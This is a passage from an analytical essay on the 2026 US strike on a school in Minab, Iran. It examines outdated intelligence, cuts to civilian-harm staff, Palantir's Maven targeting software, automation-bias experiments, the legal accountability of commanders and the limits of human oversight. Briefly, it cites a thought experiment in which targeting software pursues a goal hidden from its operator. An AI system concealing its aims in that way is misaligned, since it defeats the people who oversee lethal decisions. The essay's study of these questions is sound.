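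Hegseth cut most of this work after he became defense secretary in 2025. By the start of the war, CENTCOM had gone from ten civilian-harm specialists to one. Across the department, the number of staff doing this work fell by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

The cuts also reached the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office the Pentagon had created at Congress's direction in late 2022. Bryant told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists.

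The loss could have greatly increased each CENTCOM specialist's workload. If the specialists had spent 20 working days before the war reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets, ten people would each have had to review about five a day, and one person about 50. At 50 a day, a specialist could hardly have done more than read each target's existing entry.

But a full team might still have missed the school. Bryant said people in the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there. The wrong entry also went uncorrected for the roughly two years between the center's creation and Hegseth's cuts. The cuts removed a good chance of catching a mistake that already existed.

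### How the explanation changed

On 11 March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found that the United States was responsible for the strike and had traced it to outdated DIA data. Investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. Officials thought this unlikely and described the mistake as a common human error in wartime. CNN confirmed the role of outdated data with two sources of its own.

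The Washington Post described a larger role for AI in the campaign the same day, reporting that Maven had suggested targets, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. But a former senior defense official warned against concluding that Maven was involved in the school strike, because the site had probably been on a list for years.

A week later, Albergotti reported in Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than human analysts, including satellite images and public websites. This is reasonable for software that someone has asked to compare images or search for the school, but much less convincing for software that only retrieves and ranks existing entries, which would repeat the mistake faster.

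On 7 July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's databases contained warnings that the intelligence on some Iranian targets was years old. Common Dreams quotes the report as saying that this intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". A target could go on a strike list only with a senior officer's approval, and senior commanders approved these targets despite the warnings. Two of the three sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". Cohen repeated this account in a CNN article on 16 July, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

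This charge was more serious than the one in March because it alleged that a commander had seen a warning and accepted the risk, not just that an analyst had failed to notice that an entry was old. Cohen also reported that, as of early July, the DIA had not begun the full intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review.

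Bloomberg's September investigation drew on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan summarises their explanation as a "cascade of preventable failures": outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian protection, and overreliance on AI under time pressure. Maven had reduced work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

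EconoTimes reports, citing the same investigation, that the school site was among those Maven recommended for attack on the first day. This is the best evidence so far that AI-enabled software helped select the school, though it comes from anonymous sources. It is consistent with the view that people had listed the site long before, because Maven could have taken the old entry from the database, matched it with a weapon and presented it as a recommendation.

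Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, is overstated. The Pentagon had published no findings, and his article lists AI as one of three causes. The sources from March and September agree that the original mistake was in the data and differ mainly over why nobody caught it.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying this, but it may well be right about who had to maintain the data. Its statement also implies that staff who relied on Maven to find bad intelligence were relying on a check that Palantir had not promised. Palantir later added a feature that looks for such problems.

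David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said at a conference on 23 October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting and a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. His view does little to settle the argument, because the main accounts already agree that a human approved the strike.

### Ignored warnings and missing warnings

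CNN's sources said that commanders ignored software warnings about old intelligence. Bloomberg's sources said that staff expected software to flag the problem, but that it did not. Both accounts can be true, although they seem to conflict.

CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts may concern different software. According to Harici, the warnings CNN reported were in the databases used for target development, and both MIDB and MARS indicated that information needed updating before use. Bloomberg's sources were talking about Maven. If Maven imported the entry without its warning, an analyst looking at Maven would have seen an ordinary target.

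The senior commanders who bypassed the warnings and the staff who trusted Maven may have been different people, since the staff could have worked at a later stage. In a hypothetical case, the database marks 300 entries as out of date, and a commander approves them all anyway to save time. Maven then displays them as approved targets without the warnings, and an analyst takes their absence to mean that the intelligence is sound.

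A third possibility is that staff expected a different kind of check. Software needs only a date to warn that an entry is old, but to detect an inconsistency it has to compare the entry with other evidence, such as a playground at a "naval building". MIDB and MARS could have provided warnings about age while Maven failed to flag the inconsistency.

Some reports make the two accounts harder to reconcile. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) places the alerts inside the Pentagon's target-development platform. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a reprint of a Guardian article, cites a former senior defense official who said agencies build target databases on Maven. If the alerts appeared in Maven and the same staff saw them, those staff could not reasonably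 have believed that Maven had found no problem with the age of the data. The public reports do not establish which screen showed the alerts, or to whom.

The sources also have reasons to favour one version. An officer who approved the target might prefer to say the software gave no warning, and an analyst whose warning was ignored might prefer to blame the officer. Still, the simplest reading is that the databases identified old entries, commanders waived the requirement to update them, and some staff assumed Maven would catch whatever remained.

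Even a warning that everyone saw might have been hard to use. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 targets carry an alert that the intelligence on them is old, and six of those 600 are now schools or clinics. The alerts don't show which six, so each flagged target has a 1 per cent chance of being one of them. A commander who ignores all the alerts will be right about 594 targets but will destroy six schools or clinics. If there is no time to check all 600, the safe choice is to postpone the strikes on fixed buildings, because they can't move.

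### The strike and Maoz's argument

A false entry in the DIA's database is enough to explain the recommendation to strike the Minab school, even if Maven worked as its designers intended. No public account of the strike describes an AI system pursuing a hidden aim. In Maoz's thought experiment about a children's hospital, by contrast, the software has correct information and a goal that its operator cannot see. Mechanistic interpretability would have been little use in Minab, since a perfect view of Maven's computation would have led an investigator back to the database.

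The strike better supports the part of his argument about what overseers understand. Some staff apparently misjudged what Maven checked. Training could have taught them that Maven did not verify whether a naval building was still one, so their mistake is evidence of a failure to explain the system's limits rather than of a limit on what people can know about AI.

It is less certain that this knowledge would have saved the school. Staff who knew that Maven did not check the intelligence might have looked at a recent image themselves. But if CNN's sources are right, senior commanders had an explicit warning that the intelligence was too old to use and approved the strikes anyway.

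## Time pressure and deference to machine recommendations

Officers can understand a targeting system perfectly and still approve bad strikes if they have too little time to check its recommendations or have stopped expecting mistakes. This reason for doubting human oversight applies even if the system is transparent and has no hidden aim. It would apply equally to a list of targets typed by clerks, if the list was long and usually right.

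### The time available for each target

If *n* people share the work of approving *N* targets over a period *T*, the average time available for each target is:

time per target = *n* × *T* / *N*

US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The table compares that number with the daily average for the first 38 days.

| Rate of strikes | One approver | Twenty approvers in parallel |
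|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 340 in 24 hours | 4 minutes | 85 minutes |

This pace was new for CENTCOM. Airwars reports that CENTCOM struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night in February 2024, and that its chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify them.

Even so, 86 seconds is a poor estimate of how much scrutiny a target received. People had prepared many of the fixed targets over years, and a commander could have approved them days before the first strike. Approval is also only one stage of review, and it follows work by analysts, weaponeers and lawyers. If commanders had approved 800 of the first day's targets in advance, twenty approvers dividing the remaining 200 among themselves over 24 hours would have had nearly two and a half hours for each.

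The average can also overstate the time available for each decision, because targets do not arrive at even intervals. If 100 mobile launchers appeared within an hour, twenty approvers would have 12 minutes for each, and some of the launchers would have fired and left by then. Target information prepared in advance helps only if it is still correct, and the information about the school in Minab no longer was.

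Careful review on the day, at half an hour per target, would have taken 500 hours of work for 1,000 targets, or about 42 approvers each working a 12-hour shift. CENTCOM is not known to have published how many people approved strikes or how long they took, so we cannot tell from this calculation whether anyone rushed.

An April 2026 paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, cites laboratory research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after seven. By that measure, 86 seconds is plenty of time to read a screen. But an approver can't open the source reports, find a recent photograph and compare the two in that time, so they have to trust what the screen shows.

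### Automation bias and its causes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly made an error of omission when they relied on Maven to flag old intelligence about Minab. Hudson reports in Foreign Policy in Focus that Maven supported almost all American strikes in Iran, so either kind of error could have occurred at any point in the campaign.

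The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of good advice because a machine gave it. Kahn and colleagues cite as an example the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

One cause of automation bias is justified trust. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software can therefore prevent fewer wrongful strikes than its lower error rate suggests. Suppose a system recommends 100 bad targets in every 1,000, and reviewers catch 80 of them and approve 20. An improved system recommends only 20 bad targets in every 1,000, but because reviewers see mistakes less often, they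 pay less attention, catch four and approve 16. The system's mistakes have fallen by 80 percent, but the number of bad targets approved has fallen by only 20 percent.

Annett and Giordano describe a similar change in habits, in which users question a system less as it proves fast and consistent. They say software also influences decisions earlier, by ranking and filtering the options people see. For example, an officer might carefully examine the top ten targets but never learn what was ranked eleventh.

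Workload makes deference more likely, because checking is usually the easiest task to drop. Americans for Responsible Innovation illustrates the effect of time pressure with two friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot air defence batteries in the 2003 Iraq war. In one, the operator had less than ten seconds before a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet. The Army then had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before any launch. Later, a tactical director ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system automatically fired at another friendly aircraft. The director either did not know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure. Maven cannot fire a weapon, so it could not fail in exactly this way, but an officer could just as easily misunderstand what a click on its screen will do.

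It is also easier for an officer to agree with a machine than to disagree. Accepting a recommendation may take one click, but rejecting it requires a reason. An officer who rejects a launcher that later fires on American troops must explain an obvious mistake, whereas one who accepts a bad target can blame the software, the analysts and the lawyers. Psychologists have found that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which gives officers some reason to reject a target, but this may have little effect in a headquarters that measures its success by the number of targets it hits.

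### Experiments with civilians

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested deference with a simulated drone mission. Participants watched eight aerial pictures of buildings, each for 650 milliseconds. Four were marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but it disagreed with them in half of the 12 trials regardless of who was right.

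When the robot disagreed, 135 students changed their answers in 58.3 per cent of cases, and 423 American adults recruited online did so in 67.3 per cent. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent before the advice to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. The online group's fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Participants in both groups were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they did not treat the decision to kill casually.

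Deferring was less foolish than these results make it sound. Suppose a person is right with probability *a*, and an adviser is independently right with probability *r*. If they disagree on a question with two possible answers, the chance that the person is right is:

*a*(1 − *r*) / [*a*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *a*)]

When a student with *a* = 0.72 disagrees with a random adviser with *r* = 0.5, the probability that the student's original answer is right is 0.72, so the student should keep it. If *r* were 0.85, the probability would be 0.31, and the student should switch. It makes sense to side with whoever is more accurate, and the online participants thought that was the robot, rating its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Nobody told them which answers were correct, so they could not discover their mistake.

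Officers who approve strikes may not get much more feedback. A damage report can confirm that a building collapsed without establishing who was inside.

Holbrook and colleagues also measured how the robot's agreement or disagreement affected students' confidence. On a 100-point scale, confidence rose by about 16 points when students kept their answer after the robot agreed, and fell by about 9 points when they kept it after the robot disagreed. The students were playing a game, with no superior officer watching.

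The task was deliberately hard, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that it does not resemble how militaries really identify threats. Experiments with civilians can show that people tend to defer and which conditions make them defer more. Uncertainty was one such condition here, as students who deferred had started with an average confidence of 49, compared with 66 for those who did not. But the results of 58 and 67 per cent cannot be used to estimate how often trained staff would defer when they have intelligence files, colleagues to consult and legal duties. Civilian volunteers also do not experience the fatigue of a long shift or the influence of rank, which could make officers defer more.

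Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger experiment in 2022, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. It used the same aircraft-identification task that the West Point cadets later did, giving participants seven or ten seconds to judge each aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail. Participants were especially likely to change their answer on an adviser's recommendation if they had heard that the adviser was extensively tested. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias. Those with the least knowledge were somewhat more likely to distrust the algorithm, and those with the most were better at judging it. A short introductory course could therefore leave an officer more inclined to defer than no course would.

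### Experiments with military participants

Kahn and colleagues tested the West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with the young, university-educated part of the nine-country sample. In trials where the AI was wrong, the predicted error rate, adjusted for differences such as age and sex, was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

Both rates are far below those in the drone simulation. The measures are not identical, but much of the gap is probably because people could check the advice in these trials. The figures come from the easier trials, where participants had a picture of the aircraft and a guide to the shapes. Participants in the drone simulation had only a fading memory to go on. An officer with a recent photograph of a site is more like the cadets, while one with only a summary on a screen is more like the students.

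The reason the cadets did better than civilians is less clear. Their training in AI and in making decisions under pressure may have helped, and 14 per cent of them answered two test questions on AI correctly, compared with 0.28 per cent of the full nine-country sample. But West Point's selection of students or the three years between the two surveys could also explain the difference. The cadets judged ten aircraft in a survey that typically took 12 minutes, so the experiment could not test whether they would stay alert for 12 hours. It also measured only errors of commission, which provides little evidence of whether officers would notice a missing alert.

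Experiments with Israeli personnel and Australian trainee officers also found less deference than the drone simulation suggests. However, those experiments and the West Point one mainly asked people to judge facts or decide whether to approve a strike based on the intelligence they were given. A commander also has to weigh lives against each other, and advice may influence people more when a question has no correct answer.

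Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in command-and-control exercises. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war. A total of 6 million people would die if they saved all the civilians, compared with 4 million if they saved all the soldiers.

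The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The share who changed was almost the same with a robot adviser (49 per cent) as with a human one (48 per cent). The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed again. Sixteen of the 30 ended where they had started.

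Every cadet received advice, so some of these changes may have come from thinking about the question again. Still, their choices were far less stable than the West Point cadets' identifications of aircraft. If a planning tool presented a strike mainly in terms of the American lives it would save, a commander might accept more civilian deaths than he would have an hour earlier, without getting any facts wrong. Given the result for human advisers, replacing Maven with a staff officer would not remove this kind of influence, although the officer could not produce recommendations as quickly.

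### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known account of hurried approval comes from a user of Lavender, the Israeli system that scored Gaza residents as suspected militants. He said that he spent 20 seconds on each target, dealt with dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, quote him in their War Room article on human bottlenecks, along with another officer who complained that 36,000 more targets were always waiting.

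When the accounts appeared in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

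The military's reply does not directly contradict the user, because it describes what analysts were supposed to do and he described what he did. His account is good evidence that some checks were perfunctory, but one man's account cannot show how common they were. Analysts also passed targets to a more senior officer, so a 20-second check may not have been the only one.

His own figures suggest that the number of targets does not fully explain why his reviews were so short. Reviewing 60 targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, so he could have spent several minutes on each unless other duties filled the rest of his day. He apparently spent 20 seconds because he thought more time would add nothing, or because his superiors did not expect more.

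Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, not with the analyst's judgement. Training analysts to be sceptical would then achieve little, because they would still have orders to accept the output.

In a parallel American case, Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with Maven's algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." How alarming this is depends on what the officer was accepting. A person can confirm in a second or two that a box on a satellite image contains a truck, but can't establish that quickly whom the truck belongs to.

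During a 2019 raid in Syria on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the American ground commander called in a strike on it. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that the strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the strike was based on a mistake about who was in it.

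### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Shabibi's investigation, a partnership with the news site The Intercept, also attempted a broader test. It used Airwars' records to compare American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven's computer vision arrived there, in December 2017, with strikes in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the results:

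| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated from these figures) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Airwars builds its records from official statements, Somali news reports, photographs, videos and social media posts, according to The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*. This method can find deaths that the military does not acknowledge, but it depends on what people in dangerous areas manage to report. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information for the years before 2019, and this change of collector could have affected the later count.

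The military's figures are much lower. The War Horse reports that US Africa Command admitted killing only four civilians in Somalia over more than 13 years. They died in strikes in April 2018 and February 2019, both after Maven arrived, but four deaths are too few to establish a trend.

Most of the increase in Airwars' count came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence by itself. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so a change of this size could easily be due to chance.

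The comparison cannot show that Maven caused either increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. The Pentagon also moved approval of strikes from the White House to lower levels of command, according to Semafor's *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*. These changes would probably have increased strikes and deaths even without AI.

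Maven's early record in Somalia makes a large effect even less likely. Kraus writes that the special operators there found the software useless at first and disconnected it, and that it became helpful only over time. Maven was therefore installed but not in use for part of the "after" period.

A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) accepts that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is nearly impossible without that information. The investigation's more modest finding, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is well supported and weakens the claim that AI has already made strikes safer. Palantir told the investigators that Maven's technology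 is critical to protecting civilians, but the reply quoted by Bot Mutiny contains no figures.

The Somali data are of little use for studying automation bias because they do not include how long anyone spent on an approval. They do illustrate a different danger of speed, which is that twice as many strikes will kill about twice as many civilians if reviewers are as careful as before and each strike carries the same risk.

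### The case that human judgement remained central

Matthew Fecteau, a US Army information operations officer, sets out the defenders' case in Global Security Review. He says it is a misunderstanding to think that AI has removed people from targeting in Iran, or that people approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review. In his account, the software sorts and ranks information and proposes outcomes that must still meet rigid criteria. Analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike, and a commander decides how much risk to accept and answers for the result. He argues that no algorithm can settle whether a strike is worth carrying out, because that question is moral and political as well as technical.

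In Fecteau's view, AI has shortened the work before the decision. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles and drove away before American forces could strike the launchers, because people had to sift the surveillance data by hand. Software that combines the data in minutes can give a commander the same evidence sooner without reducing scrutiny.

Defenders can also point to mistakes people make without AI. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and Maven played no part in it. A member of the Maven team later argued that those people would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds earlier. Nobody can verify that. But Kraus describes a raid in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, and such a tool might also detect a child whom people overlook.

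Writing for Perry World House, Lauren Kahn makes a more qualified version of the argument. She agrees that merely placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, but argues that handing technical detail to software can give people more time for larger questions, including whether a strike is legal. More human control is also not always safer. Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier, because the computer flies the first moments better and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. Armed forces can also dictate how their members train and use equipment more than most civilian employers can.

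Whether AI frees time for checking depends on how a headquarters uses the time saved. Suppose an analyst used to spend 58 minutes of each hour gathering data on one target and two minutes judging it, and software cuts the gathering to six minutes. With the same gain in efficiency, the analyst could use the hour either to check one target more carefully, for 54 minutes, or to get through seven targets with two minutes of judgment each, as before.

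McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) warn in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, that AI can generate targets faster than people can validate them. This is harmful only if armed forces strike targets they have not validated, and on most days CENTCOM struck far fewer targets than Maven could process. But on the first day it struck ten times as many as it could have without Maven, so at least some of the time Maven saved probably went into more strikes.

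Fecteau argues convincingly that people held the authority to decide. His claim that they did not approve strikes in seconds is plausible for prepared targets, but he offers no data on how long reviews took. He also concedes much to the critics, as he fears that AI-generated recommendations give an impression of certainty that encourages "agreement instead of scrutiny", and that people will increasingly confirm a model's logic when they should challenge it.

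### How people cope with too many decisions

Hill and Gerras think this fear understates the problem. They compare the people in a fast targeting process to Lucy and Ethel in a 1950s television comedy, who have to wrap chocolates on an accelerating conveyor belt. When they fall behind, they eat the chocolates and stuff them into their clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt sped up.

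Hill and Gerras predict that officers who cannot keep up will improvise in a similar way, by bundling decisions, deferring to the software or changing its settings. These shortcuts all keep a person formally in charge, but an officer who cut the information shown with each target, for example, would clear the queue faster and hide the detail that would have justified a refusal.

If commanders approve targets in batches, Fecteau's description could be accurate even though each target gets little scrutiny. Suppose one commander approves 1,000 targets in 24 hours, in 20 batches of 50. The log would show an average of 72 minutes per approval, which looks careful, but each target would have received an average of 86 seconds. A useful record would have to include the time spent on each target and the number of targets reviewers rejected.

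Hill and Gerras support their forecast with organisational theory and the Lavender interviews, not with data from the war in Iran. CNN reported that commanders waived warnings about old intelligence for expediency, which fits the forecast but does not establish that the commanders approved those targets in batches. Hill and Gerras do not want more human review. They expect militaries to let machines make lethal decisions, and suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a hurried officer with a decision aid.

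Their conclusion assumes that nobody can slow the pace of targeting. That is true when missiles are approaching a ship, and nearly true when a launcher is about to leave. It is much less true for a building that has been on a target list for ten years. Had CENTCOM spread the first day's fixed targets over two days, the same staff would have had twice as long to review each one. But Iran would also have had an extra day to move people and equipment out of the sites that were still standing.

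## Who is answerable for a wrongful strike

The Pentagon places responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool on the operator and the chain of command, even if the operator had only 86 seconds to approve a target. But "responsibility" can mean that a person is guilty of a crime, that a state has broken the law and owes compensation, or that a government must explain what happened and prevent it from happening again. The operator's state of mind is central only to criminal guilt.

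| Kind of accountability | Who answers | What the approving officer must have known |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | An individual | For a war crime, that the target was civilian or, on a wider view of the law, that there was a serious risk of it. For dereliction of duty, that he had a duty to check |
| State responsibility | The United States | Nothing in particular, if its forces as a whole failed to take feasible precautions |
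| Duty to explain and correct | The Pentagon and the government | Nothing beforehand, but he must tell investigators what he saw and did |

An officer can therefore be innocent of any crime while his government owes compensation for the strike he approved.

### The rules of targeting

Suppose software recommends a building as a weapons depot, an officer approves the strike, and the building is a school. Under the principle of *distinction*, attackers may aim only at military objectives. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that whether a building qualifies depends on what it is at the time of the attack, regardless of its former use. On a strict reading, the officer has broken the rule even if he sincerely believed the building was a depot. The United States qualifies the rule so that a reasonable belief held in good faith is enough to comply. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School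 Strike*, doubts for a similar reason that the attack in Minab violated distinction.

On the American reading, the officer's defence depends on whether he had good grounds to trust this kind of recommendation. The law also requires attackers to presume that a school is civilian if they are in doubt. That presumption offers little protection when the screen shows a label with no sign of uncertainty, because the officer has no doubt. A warning that the label is ten years old ought to make him doubt it.

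*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Because the rule depends on what the attacker expects, an officer whose file describes a school as an empty depot can comply with it and still kill the children inside. In Maoz's thought experiment, an officer who saw a forecast of damage to the hospital would have to weigh it. If the software hid the forecast, whoever designed the display would bear much of the fault.

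The duty to take *feasible precautions* matters most when a recommendation is wrong. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not joined the 1977 treaty that this rule comes from, but it accepts the rule as customary law. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available, so a building that has long been on a target list requires much more checking than a launcher about to drive away. Rona concludes that the Minab strike "almost certainly" breached this duty.

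Kumar (2026) of Human Rights Watch, in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, writes that the Pentagon's law-of-war manual requires people to judge targets in good faith on the information they have, and does not treat poor military judgement as a violation in itself. Australia, France and some other countries interpret the duty more strictly, as requiring accurate intelligence about protected buildings before an attack. Kumar also cites commentators who argue that a precaution may be beyond a junior officer's authority but feasible for a senior one. An approver with 86 seconds cannot order new imagery, but the commander who decided to strike 1,000 targets in a day could have postponed some of them.

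The duty may also cover people who never see the target. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo argues that if staff fed a targeting platform outdated data, that failure to configure it properly would itself breach the duty. She made this conditional argument in March, when investigators thought AI was probably not to blame. Bloomberg's September account of Maven's role makes it more relevant.

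### When a mistake becomes a crime

Breaking the law of war is not always a war crime. Rona helped draft the International Criminal Court's definitions of crimes, and recalls that the drafters deliberately left out failures to take precautions because they considered the standard too vague. The court has no jurisdiction over Minab in any case, he writes, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

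A prosecutor would therefore have to prove a different crime, such as attacking civilians or launching an indiscriminate attack, including its *mental element*, the state of mind that makes the act criminal. An officer acts with intent if he knows the building is a school and attacks it anyway. He is reckless if he realises there is a serious and unjustifiable risk that it is a school and goes ahead. He is negligent if he fails to consider that risk when he should have.

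Lawyers disagree about recklessness. Just Security reads the ICC's statute as requiring intent and knowledge, which an honest mistake does not meet. Kumar cites the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held in 2003 that a person who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully". In the American military, she adds, "willfully" generally means deliberately. The same officer could be guilty under one standard and innocent under another:

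| The officer's state of mind | ICC statute | Yugoslavia tribunal's standard | Dereliction under US military law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it was a school | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Realised there was a serious risk and ignored it | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty | Guilty if he had a duty to check |
| Trusted the software and never considered an error | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty if he negligently skipped a required check |

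Just Security considers dereliction of duty the most realistic charge because it does not require proof that anyone meant to hit a school, though prosecutors would have to tie the failure to a particular person who had a duty to prevent it. The charge applies only to uniformed service members, so the defense secretary could not face it.

Rona argues that the failure in Minab was also a crime under the US War Crimes Act. The Act incorporates a 1907 rule that attackers must take all necessary steps to spare buildings dedicated to "religion, art, science, or charitable purposes". Schools are not on the list, but he thinks they fit. This part of his case is weak, because another article of the same regulations names education separately from art and science, which suggests that the drafters could have listed it here too. If he is right, a future administration could bring charges at any time,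 because the Act allows the death penalty when a war crime kills someone, and crimes punishable by death have no time limit for prosecution.

CNN's report that commanders overrode warnings about old intelligence makes recklessness easier to argue. In the earlier example of 600 targets with such warnings, an officer who approves one of them takes a 1 per cent risk of hitting a school or clinic. If the risks are independent, the probability that a commander who waives the checks for all 600 will hit at least one is:

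1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998

The commander is almost certain to destroy a protected building, even though no single approval looks reckless. Whether a court would agree depends partly on which decision prosecutors charged, the one about the list or the one about the school.

### Command responsibility

*Command responsibility* makes commanders criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish. Just Security says a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but that is the ICC statute's test for civilian superiors. The statute's test for military commanders is easier to meet because it also covers those who "should have known" in the circumstances.

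Command responsibility is hard to apply to the Minab strike because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If everyone below the commander honestly believed the building was a naval facility, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. A commander who personally approved the target despite a warning would be liable, if at all, for his own decision.

Rona considers the people who set targeting policy more exposed to liability than those who carried it out. Subordinates who follow an unlawful order are liable only if they knew it was unlawful or if it was manifestly unlawful, like an order to kill prisoners. He suggests that prosecutors could use Hegseth's words, such as his call for "maximum lethality" over "tepid legality", if they could show that his policies changed the rules and that the changes led to the strike. No public evidence yet shows both.

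### Whether opacity leaves nobody to blame

Some philosophers argue that AI undermines blame, and that better evidence would not solve the problem. People normally blame someone for a harm only if that person could have foreseen and prevented it. An officer cannot foresee the mistakes of a network that nobody can interpret. The engineers could not have predicted the particular mistake, and the commander knew only that the system had passed its tests. Punishing the software would be pointless. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

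Someone may be blamed regardless. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who absorbs the blame for a system he did not control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Punishing the operator protects the technology and the organisation that chose it. Jackson and Spitler apply the idea to Minab in *The Future of AI in Warfare* and suggest that the United States may call the strike human error and consider the matter closed.

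The Pentagon's emphasis on the operator's responsibility and Palantir's denial of responsibility for the data both make such an outcome possible. But it has not happened yet. Nobody has publicly named the approver, and reports since July have put more of the blame on senior commanders. Rona describes a danger closer to the known facts, in which responsibility is spread so widely that neither the people who control the AI nor those who provide the last check have much reason to fear the consequences of a mistake.

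People can also be to blame for a wrongful strike without having been able to foresee that particular strike. If a haulage company sends out a lorry with worn brakes and it crashes, people rightly blame the company, even though it could not have known where the crash would happen. A commander who adopts a targeting system without knowing its error rate, or who waives the checks on its data, takes a similar risk. When a system is opaque, blame therefore often shifts from the officer who clicked "approve" to people who made earlier decisions.

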